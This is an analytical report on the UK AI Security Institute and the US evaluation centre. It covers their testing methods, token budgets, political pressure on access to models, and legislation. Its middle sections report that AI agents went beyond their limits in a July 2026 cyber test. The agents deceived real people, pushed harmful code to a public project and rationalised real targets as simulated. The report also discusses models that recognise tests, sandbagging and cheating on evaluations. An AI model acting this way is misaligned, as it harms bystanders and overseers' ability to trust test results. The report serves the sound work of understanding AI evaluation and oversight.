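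The British test added evidence that a company report could not. The NCSC's own experts had reviewed the design of the simulated network, so its officials knew what the models had overcome. Haigh also used the institute's estimate of how far open-weight models lag to predict when attackers might have similar tools without safeguards. The institute probably made the advice more urgent and more specific, but it did not change the recommended defences.

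TRT Haber reports that officials gave the findings to Prime Minister Andy Burnham before his statement on 30 November about keeping AI under human control. That shows the institute had access to him, though he may already have held the view. Beaumont also describes exercises and briefings that helped departments plan for new AI capabilities, but no published account explains what a department did differently afterwards.

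Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, also responded to the escapes during testing in the summer, calling them a "serious reminder of the risks AI capabilities pose" and asking for strong safeguards and real-time oversight (UKTN's *NCSC concerned over 'unsanctioned actions' of frontier AI models* (2026)). The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have been enough to prompt that warning.

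### Do the tests give developers credibility without constraining them?

Critics of voluntary testing can argue that developers gain more from it than the public does. A developer can advertise that governments have examined its model, even though those governments cannot require it to change anything. If testing worked this way, developers would publicise favourable results, make only cheap repairs and release their models regardless of what the testers found.

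The companies value their association with the institutes. OpenAI wrote that outside analysis "builds accountability and trust" in its systems and listed greater adoption of AI among the benefits of the work. Anthropic names the institutes in its list of voluntary commitments. When it restored access to Fable 5, it told customers that the US centre's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong".

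But some repairs took a lot of work. Anthropic redesigned part of its defences, and OpenAI's engineers spent months with the British testers and built them special versions of OpenAI's systems. The UK institute has also published results that reflect badly on the companies. It reported breaking every system it tested, and it named GPT-6 Astra when it described the unauthorised attacks. These reports give customers reasons to doubt the companies' assurances as well as reasons to accept them.

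Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University who studies AI and cybersecurity, told CyberScoop in 2025 that each new release of commercial models was harder to jailbreak, and that coding tools were less careful about malicious requests. This is one person's experience, but it did not depend on the institutes or the developers.

The objection is much stronger for releases. Developers kept control of release decisions throughout, and the one clear case of compulsion came from export controls. As those controls ended, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the government's evaluators, and a large amount of computing power. It presented these promises partly as a continuation of earlier work, but the timing suggests that the brief use of export controls may have gained the testers more than their own findings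 had.

The objection also applies more to the American centre than to the British institute. The centre has stopped publishing full reports on American models, so the public knows its opinion of Fable 5's safeguards only from Anthropic. A company gains the credibility that critics describe when it can quote a favourable government verdict without the full report being public. The centre could correct much of this by publishing a short summary whenever a developer cites its results.

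## How far can the tests be trusted?

A favourable government verdict is only as reliable as the test behind it. Success at a task is strong evidence that a model has the skill, but failure is much weaker evidence that the skill is missing, because the cause may be a small budget, a broken tool or a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Outsiders can rarely check which of these caused a failure. In July 2026 the UK institute also found that testing can be dangerous, when agents in one of its cyber evaluations acted against real people.

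### How much a model may spend

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) argues that a score measured at one fixed token limit understates what the newest models can do. The institute raised the limit in steps on its suite of short hacking tasks. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when models had at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. At limits below 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's February estimate of progress had used a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

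The effect on time horizons was larger. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the leading models' 80% horizon was about 2 hours, and with 50 million it was about 14 hours. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit. If the institute's earlier doubling time of 4.7 months held over that year, the steeper trend would mean a doubling roughly every three months.

Long tasks suffer most from a low limit. On the institute's hacking tasks and METR's programming tasks, the fewest tokens that any model needed rose with the time a skilled person would take:

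tokens needed ≈ constant × (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first and doesn't affect the short ones.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in detail. The researchers ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five attempts per task, and let the models submit revised answers. In the cyber tests, models received automatic feedback on whether they had succeeded. Some real attackers would get less help, although an intruder usually knows whether a break-in has worked. All 12 models came from Anthropic or OpenAI, so the pattern may differ for other developers.

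Extra tokens do not always improve scores. On a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual token limit. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, so a rising average can hide declines on individual tasks. Still, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the institute warned that tests with low token budgets could distort decisions about whether to release a model.

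Scores can also be wrong because the test did not work as planned. UK AISI staff reviewed 6,390 transcripts of agent tests and found refusals and tool-use faults, both of which can make a capable model look weak. In July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some successes may not reflect the skill that the testers wanted to measure. Reading transcripts catches some of these problems, but it takes much longer than counting successes.

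### Models that recognise a test

Unlike hacking tests, which measure what a model can do, alignment tests have to establish what a model will do when it has the chance to misbehave. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes alignment tests as "still nascent". Their results mean little if a model behaves well only because it has recognised the test.

In April 2026 the institute's engineers tested how much an AI agent could learn about its surroundings. They placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on their own research platform and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

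A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. This would make a dangerous model look safe, and a tester who saw only the score could not tell sandbagging from a lack of skill. The institute has evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging, but has no routine check that would let a reader rule it out for a published score.

### Tests that go out of date

The Zero Energy range took five months to build, and in its first published results two models succeeded on every completed run. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it more than doubles during a five-month build, so the builders have to design for models that do not yet exist.

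When every strong model passes a test, success rates do not show which is better. Testers therefore had to compare the two Astra models on Zero Energy by time and cost. The Last Ones is more informative because testers can compare the partial progress of models that never finish.

METR (2026) expects many benchmarks that compare models with people to stop being useful as models become very good. The UK institute's biology questions are close to that point. Once the best model scores about 60% higher than people with doctorates, a further gain has no obvious human equivalent, and officials cannot easily judge how much more dangerous the next model is.

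### Results that outsiders cannot check

Raconteur counted two detailed British evaluations of named models, alongside combined figures for 22 anonymous models and 1.8 million attempts to make them misbehave. The cyber evaluations of 2026 improved on this by naming the models, but the tasks remain secret. The US centre has published even less about American models.

Different testers do not reliably get the same answer, which makes secrecy matter more. In its account of the international exercises, the AI Security Institute acknowledged that "small methodological changes can have a large impact" on results. A reader who has only the score cannot tell whether another competent team would have reached it.

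Institutes could publish some of the missing information, such as the assumptions behind their tests, without releasing any test questions. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that evaluators should state and defend these assumptions, which include that they have thought of the important threats, that their test tasks are good substitutes for real harm, and that today's models are a guide to future ones.

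### The incident of July 2026

On 4 August 2026 the UK institute disclosed that agents had gone beyond their task during a cyber evaluation. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

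In the most serious case, an agent deceived real people while trying to get harmful code into a public software project. The person reviewing the code rejected it, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

Both of Sol's actions came from one of its 35 runs. The other nine affected runs were Mythos 5's, about a fifth of its 43. Those nine were not independent, because some agents reused material that earlier ones had left online. This makes the rate a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere.

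To measure the agents' full ability, the testers had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The agents did not break out of their sandbox. The testers had not told them to avoid deceiving people or attacking real websites. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task look impossible within its limits. But the error does not fully explain the conduct, since some agents acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task.

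A year earlier, AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* had warned that more capable models are harder to evaluate safely. But staff had accepted open internet access when models were weaker and, by AISI's own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

Staff stopped the tests within an hour of discovering the problem, but the unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. Nobody was watching the test itself in real time, and the alert came from general security monitoring, which detected unusual data leaving the institute's systems.

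### The pause and the three changes

The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before it resumed them:

- **Internet access:** tighter network controls, with staff having to justify access for each test instead of granting it by default.
- **Monitoring:** systems that watch a test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- **Test design:** limits set in advance on what an agent could do if it went beyond its instructions, and extra checks that the intended solution works.

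AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reported that the institute had made all three security improvements with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI called this the first phase of the work and resumed most of its testing that week. By December it had published the Zero Energy results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so demanding cyber tests were running again.

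The institute also planned an independent review by METR, and the two were still discussing its scope in August. It began searching old tests for similar behaviour that staff had missed. By August it had scanned about 40,000 transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Did the model know the targets were real?

The answer affects how much we can infer from the incident about ordinary use. The institute and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October, and neither supports the view that Mythos 5 simply mistook real people for part of the exercise. If that were the whole explanation, better-labelled tests might solve the problem.

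The institute's researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions up to the attack and let it continue. They then edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the attack rate did not fall. The model often agreed that the attack would be harmful and then went ahead. When it justified itself, it wrongly concluded that the targets were simulated, and it never mistook a simulated target for a real one. The researchers called this "motivated reasoning".

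Anthropic restarted the task from a chosen point in the transcript, after the model had already failed at the intended task. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The 83% is therefore not the chance that a fresh run would end in an attack.

These experiments complicate research on test awareness, because a model's statement that it is in a simulation may be an excuse for what it was going to do anyway. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations also disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. Both would produce the same score, but greater awareness would mean that the test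 had stopped working.

### Criticism and replies

The incident drew criticism. Country News described the safeguards around agent testing as lax, and the software developer Willison (2026) introduced the news with "It happened again." Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the institute had caught the behaviour and stopped it quickly, and that finding such behaviour was its job (The Indian Express). He was right that disclosure is useful, but "quickly" is more generous than the institute's own account. The institute acknowledged that in several cases the outcome depended on people being alert and that the margin was narrow.

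The law firm Pinsent Masons reports a different suspicion, that the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products. Little evidence supports this. The institute's account reflects badly on its own precautions, and GitHub, which hosts the software project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules.

Private testers have had similar failures. Anthropic traced four incidents in its own testing to evaluations built by a single partner, where a configuration error left internet access open. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* responds to such cases by recommending that every evaluation leave a record of the software version, the settings and who approved them, so that a customer can find out months later whether a newly discovered error affected its results. The US centre's October guidance goes part of the way by advising testers to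 preserve models and test environments when an investigation needs them. Requiring such records would make government tests easier to audit without making the tests public.

Other critics think testing before release gets too much weight. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, but that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. It recommends staged releases, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. The UK institute has moved in this direction by running test attacks on the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own agents, and published its first lessons from this work in July 2026.

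In a related criticism, Anthropic argued in November that single prompts and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops (Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). The criticism applies in part to the refusal tests in the US centre's assessment of GLM-5.2.

### What money and access would fix

More money would largely solve the problem of small token budgets. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $2.30 per million tokens. At that price, ten attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, would cost at most about $82,000 per model. Testing forty models would cost about $3.3 million, which is less than 4% of the British institute's annual budget but about a third of what the US centre receives from Congress. More money would also pay for monitoring and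 for several new ranges at once, so that a replacement is ready when the current range becomes too easy, though it would not make any single range last longer.

Limited access to models is a separate constraint, which better testing methods can't overcome. Anthropic did not give the UK institute its Mythos 5.1 model before launch in September 2026. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Fuller access would also help with models that recognise tests, because testers could compare how a model behaves in an evaluation with records of its behaviour in real use.

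Some limits are inherent to testing. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success proves a model can do at least that much, but it is unclear how far the ability carries over to other settings. No number of failures can prove that a model is safe, however many tokens it was given.

Making a test more realistic can also make it less safe. Open internet access made the July test more like a real attack, but it put real people at risk. The new network controls reduce that risk, but they also make the range less like the real internet and may give an agent one more sign that it is in a test.

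## Would the capacity survive a change of political will?

Much of the expertise would probably survive, because it consists of trained people, free software and published methods that no minister can withdraw. Leadership, permission to publish and access to unreleased models are much less secure. In 2026 the US government interrupted British access to American models, the US centre lost two directors, and White House officials told it to stop publishing model assessments. Neither the British nor the US body has a law of its own to protect it, and the bills that might change this were still proposals in early December.

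### The request to withhold models

When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, it offered the model only to a set of American organisations. According to ITPro, this was the first time the company had left the UK institute out of its pre-release testing, though it had given American testers access. British officials told the Financial Times they saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

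On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. According to Politico, as relayed by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Sean Cairncross heads. A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

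A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard. The timing was awkward for Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, who had spent that week at the United Nations arguing that the institute should play a leading role in global AI safety. He had also met President Trump two days before the story appeared. Trump had dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". British officials played down the effect of the request and said the two countries were still working closely together.

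Henry de Zoete, who leads the institute, told Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons business committee, in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The two companies treated the institute differently even though OpenAI began releasing Astra in the same week as Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. If the policy already applied to every model, OpenAI may have waited until the American tests were finished.

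It is also uncertain whether the White House caused Anthropic's decision. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents the request as the cause, while Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give more partners access as quickly as possible.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), developers could again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had commented by then.

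Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1, 40 days passed between the launch and the reported reversal. Access seems to have returned, at least at OpenAI, because the institute tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November.

### What a loss of access would cost

September's request was the second interruption in four months. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Bloomberg described the order as a block on releasing the models to any foreign national, which would presumably have included the British government's testers.

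On both occasions, British politicians were still interested in the institute, and its budget and staff were intact. But its most valuable asset depended on another government's political will.

The cost of such an interruption depends on how the developer releases the model:

- If the public can use the model, the institute can test it from launch day. But it would have to test the version with safeguards, and it could no longer report flaws before criminals had a chance to use them.
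- If only selected American organisations can use the model, as with Mythos 5.1, the institute cannot test it at all until the developer widens access.
- If the model is open-weight, a request to withhold it has no effect, because anyone can download it.

If every American developer permanently stopped sharing restricted models, the institute could still test open-weight models, which trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in its hacking tests. But ministers might not see a new level of hacking skill measured until about the time attackers could use it without safeguards. Britain would lose the early warning on which its cyber defence agency based its advice in December.

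A British law would only partly solve this problem. If Parliament had required Anthropic to submit Mythos 5.1 in September, the law would have conflicted with the White House's request not to. Anthropic could have avoided the conflict by keeping the model out of Britain, as it did anyway. The EU would have much the same difficulty, because its AI Act covers models that developers offer in Europe.

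### The American centre's year

The US centre also had political troubles in 2026. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, according to AP. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has been acting director since.

In about April, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, invited two White House officials, Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, to help him manage the centre, according to a report in The Information that Reuters summarised. Kratsios directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Cairncross was also among the officials who reportedly told the centre in June to stop publishing assessments, and his office made the September request about the British institute. He had gained influence over both bodies within six months, without any new law.

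On 4 October, Trump announced a new "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting with the heads of the largest American AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal work on AI to keep the United States ahead.

Five days later the force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. The centre's guidance, published the following week, only asked companies to report them voluntarily. It is unclear which legal power, if any, supports the force's demand.

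On 12 October, The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November, AP reported that, according to two former officials, the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be an early stage of the same plan or a looser arrangement. The centre was still formally part of the Commerce Department.

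The centre nonetheless kept testing models and later published more assessments and guidance, so a small technical team can evidently work for months without a permanent director. But an acting head who also runs the parent agency will find some decisions harder than a permanent director would, such as whether to resist an order not to publish.

### Could closeness to the White House help?

Some observers think the move could strengthen the centre, AP reports, because working closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. It needs both, as its funding has stayed at $10 million a year since 2024. Kratsios has already told Congress that the centre would benefit from more resources, so it would have a sympathetic manager with access to the president.

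A White House official gave The Information another reason, saying that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders should be closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions. The events of June support this, since the centre's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision to force Anthropic's model offline. Testers in the same building as the decision-makers might have been able to explain how serious the reported jailbreak was.

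However, critics told AP they fear that officials will soften the centre's findings. Caroline Siegel Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, wanted "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy. AP compared the centre with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, which publishes its data and sets national safety standards. Carmakers and buyers can check those results, but the public knows almost nothing about the centre's tests of American models.

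The move could also make the centre less durable. A president can create a White House task force by announcement, and the next can abolish it the same way. The centre probably has about 30 staff, so three senior people are a large part of its leadership. If they became presidential advisers, they might have more influence until January 2029 but none afterwards, and the centre would have lost its most experienced managers.

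Britain's institute has also moved closer to the centre of government. The government now lists it as part of the Cabinet Office, although the website that carries its two directors' letter to the prime minister still places it in the science department (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The directors warned Burnham about the risks of AI, and he asked them to publish the letter. Closeness to political leaders therefore need not lead to secrecy. However, the warning supported a policy that Burnham wanted to promote, and an unwelcome finding would be a harder test of this openness.

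The benefits to the American centre are still only predicted. AP's figures from November show no increase in funding, and the centre has published no full report on an American model since 2024. If the move does strengthen the centre, outsiders should see the difference first in its funding and published reports.

### Neither body has its own statute

The British institute is an administrative unit of the government. Ministers created it without an act of Parliament and could rename it, change its priorities and move it between departments in the same way. In principle they could also close it without a vote.

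The government promised in January 2025 to change this and to consult shortly on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the institute would receive statutory powers. In a written answer (*AI Security Institute*), the minister repeated the view that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use.

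Almost two years after the promise, Britain still has no legislative framework for frontier AI, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out. The committee of MPs published its report on 18 November. It calls the institute's work invaluable but warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee three things:

- access to new models before release;
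- disclosure of incidents;
- action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

The MPs also concede that most of the strongest models come from companies based in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction.

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. The Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the proposal. A new regulator, separate from the institute, could require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend services. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and the institute would supply the evidence.

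Keeping the two bodies separate has support outside Parliament. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making the AI Security Institute an independent arm's-length public body, which ministers would fund but not run from day to day. The think tank opposes turning it into a regulator because it believes this would threaten the AI Security Institute's reputation as a trusted technical body.

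Separation may protect that trust less than its supporters hope. If a regulator could use the institute's findings to block a release, companies would have a reason to share less with the institute, even if the institute didn't issue the order itself. The institute would then need a legal right to see models to make up for some of the lost goodwill. Even so, an arm's-length body would have an advantage over the present arrangement because ministers would find it harder to stop a publication or dismiss a director, both of which happened in Washington.

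The US centre also exists because of executive decisions. The Commerce Department created it by announcement, and Lutnick renamed and redirected it in the same way. Congress funds it each year, but the House bill that would authorise $20 million annually for it has not become law.

### What the new Congress could do

The midterm elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for AI legislation. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to help write bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction.

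The most advanced proposal in Lau and colleagues' account is the FRONTIER Act. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking it after the election and might go ahead without its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. He also sponsored the House bill to fund the centre. The new version would

- override state AI laws only when they are less strict;
- require companies to report more safety incidents;
- add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help to build their successors.

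None of the reported changes concerns the centre's legal status, but they could make the centre more necessary, because someone in government would have to understand the reports and audits.

Other proposals go much further. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an outline for legislation that included independent safety tests and government authority to block unsafe models (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). He also suggested that companies might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei's support for letting a government stop a release matters for the institutes because his company gives them access, although publishing an outline commits him to little.

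Trump remains president until January 2029, and he has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even a law that Trump was willing to sign would usually need four Republican senators. Obernolte's reluctance therefore matters more than the size of the Democratic majority suggests.

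Funding may be easier, because Congress has to pass spending bills every year and members of both parties have supported a larger budget for the centre. Oversight is easier still, because committee chairs don't need the president's signature to ask why the centre stopped publishing. Democrats also plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Some party leaders are considering a special committee on AI, but incoming chairs have lobbied against one to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

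### Britain's plans for the institute

In Britain, political support for the institute was stronger in December 2026 than at any time since its foundation. The October Budget that raised its funding also included £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute's main budget settlement runs to 2029–30, beyond the next general election, which is due by August 2029. A new government could reopen that settlement, but the institute's funding is still more secure than that of a body that depends on Congress every year.

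Burnham set out further plans on 30 November, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and offer the institute's expertise to other countries. The institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also asked AI companies to work with the institute on the standards.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would rest on four principles:

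- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The third principle describes much of the institute's current work. If the G20 adopted it, governments would have a diplomatic basis for asking developers to admit outside testers, though such a compact would probably not be legally binding.

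Burnham based his argument on the institute's advice. Its directors wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, while stressing that they were "highly uncertain". They added that no reliable evidence showed current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

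These plans make the institute more prominent and expose it to new risks. Britain wants global rules, but Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in AI, and LBC expects this to remain a source of friction. American companies supply most of the models the institute tests, so a dispute over the G20 could put its access at risk again. American officials might also worry that a British body advising many governments would pass on what it learned from unreleased models.

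Domestic support is recent and depends partly on events. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying AI seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office in July. A commentator at UnHerd thought it took the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and the institute's letter to get his attention. If attacks became less frequent, his interest might fade as quickly as it grew.

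Ministers have also not decided what they want from legislation. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that the government was struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. A few days later Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and to examine how companies could report near misses (Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*). The committee of MPs has asked for the government's G20 objectives within three months, by mid-February 2027, and said that international talks must not delay safeguards at home.

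### What could go within a month

The British and American institutes have both stayed open through the largest political changes so far. The British one has worked under three prime ministers from two parties, and the American one under two presidents who disagree on most other AI policy. The losses in 2026 were less severe than closure, but they happened quickly.

| What was lost | How it happened | Position in early December 2026 |
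|---|---|---|
| The US centre's director | Fired within days of starting, April | The head of NIST is acting director |
| Publication by the US centre | Instruction from White House officials, June | Guidance and reports on Chinese models resumed, but no full report on an American model |
| Worldwide access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US export controls, June | Restored after 18 days |
| British access to new American models | White House request, reported 24 September | Reportedly restored on 11 October |

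Officials reversed some of these decisions as informally as they had made them. The reversals are reassuring, but the institutes cannot rely on officials to do the same again.

People, software and published methods would last longer. If Britain closed its institute, its specialists could move to local organisations such as Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, or the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report 12,500 jobs in the wider British AI testing and assurance industry. Some specialists would probably go to American developers instead. Many senior staff are on 24-month contracts, so a government could also lose the team gradually by not renewing them, without announcing a closure.

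Inspect, the institute's testing software, is open source, so users could keep running it if the institute closed. Someone else would need to maintain it, because testing tools become outdated as models change. The international network's guidance would also remain available, and no single member could withdraw it.

Unpublished work is much more vulnerable. Most of the US centre's 40 or more evaluations exist only inside the government and the companies it tested, so outsiders would be left with almost nothing from them if the centre closed. The same goes for the British institute's secret tasks, although SpecterOps and the National Cyber Security Centre know at least part of how the Zero Energy network works. Publishing more would therefore also preserve more of the work if either body closed.

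Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to rely less on early access. They suggest that it help set requirements for British firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure, so that the country's accreditation service could certify those firms. They also propose long-term research on verifying what AI systems and agents do, in partnership with ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research. None of this depends on an American company's consent. But setting those requirements would need a political decision to widen the institute's remit. The institute's advice might also become less useful if its staff lost access to the strongest models.

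A closed institute would also take time to rebuild. Britain announced its taskforce in April 2023 and began pre-deployment testing by February 2024, about ten months later, with strong support from the Prime Minister and plenty of money. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows more than fourfold in ten months. A government that changed its mind could download the old software on the first day but would have to redesign its hardest tests for much stronger models.

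## Was the capacity worth the attention spent creating it?

A burst of public alarm about AI in 2023 helped create the institutes, but it may also have pushed companies and governments to develop AI faster. If it did, the institutes' work has to make up for the lost time. It probably does, because most of the evidence that people worried about AI sped up its development concerns events before 2023. But nobody has measured the effect, and a few reasonable changes to the assumptions would reverse this conclusion.

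### The claim under test

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The Bletchley summit followed in November.

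Warnings that advanced AI could end civilisation made it a concern for governments. In the favourable view, the warnings gave governments a reason to hire people who could test it. Critics argue that they also advertised the technology, because investors and generals would feel unable to ignore anything that powerful. These critics are mostly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match people at most intellectual work.

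The British taskforce dates from April 2023, about a month after the letter appeared. Governments usually take longer than that to agree £100 million in funding, so ChatGPT was probably the main reason for the taskforce. The warnings more plausibly influenced the later decisions to focus the taskforce on safety, hold the summit and make the institute permanent.

### Did the warnings attract investment?

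In the Salon article *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), the philosopher and historian Émile Torres argues that the people who feared AGI most have done more than anyone else to bring it about. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who calls AGI the biggest risk of the century, invested early in DeepMind and led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. In 2010 Demis Hassabis spoke at a conference whose founders included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, and the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis then asked Thiel for the money that launched DeepMind. Sam Altman wrote in 2023, partly as a joke, that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI".

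*Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, by the blogger henryaj, adds that people worried about AI safety also made technical contributions to AI's progress. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei helped to invent a training method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers. They meant it as a safety technique, but it also turned programs that only continued a text into useful assistants. Researchers with similar worries worked out how predictably models improve with size, which made expensive training runs less risky for investors. Christiano later became head of AI safety at the US centre, so he contributed both to AI's progress and to the government's capacity to work on its safety.

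All this is good evidence that a small group of worried people affected who built advanced AI, and perhaps how soon. But nearly all of it happened before 2023. Tallinn's investments and the training method would have had the same effect if nobody had published an open letter, so they don't count against the attention that helped create the institutes. henryaj also concedes that the technology might have arrived anyway.

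The evidence from 2023 is thinner. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later. In *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, Albergotti (2023) noted that companies and consumers had "only accelerated" their adoption of AI in the six months after the letter. A year after publishing the letter, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up. The letter failed to achieve a pause, but that does not show that it caused the acceleration.

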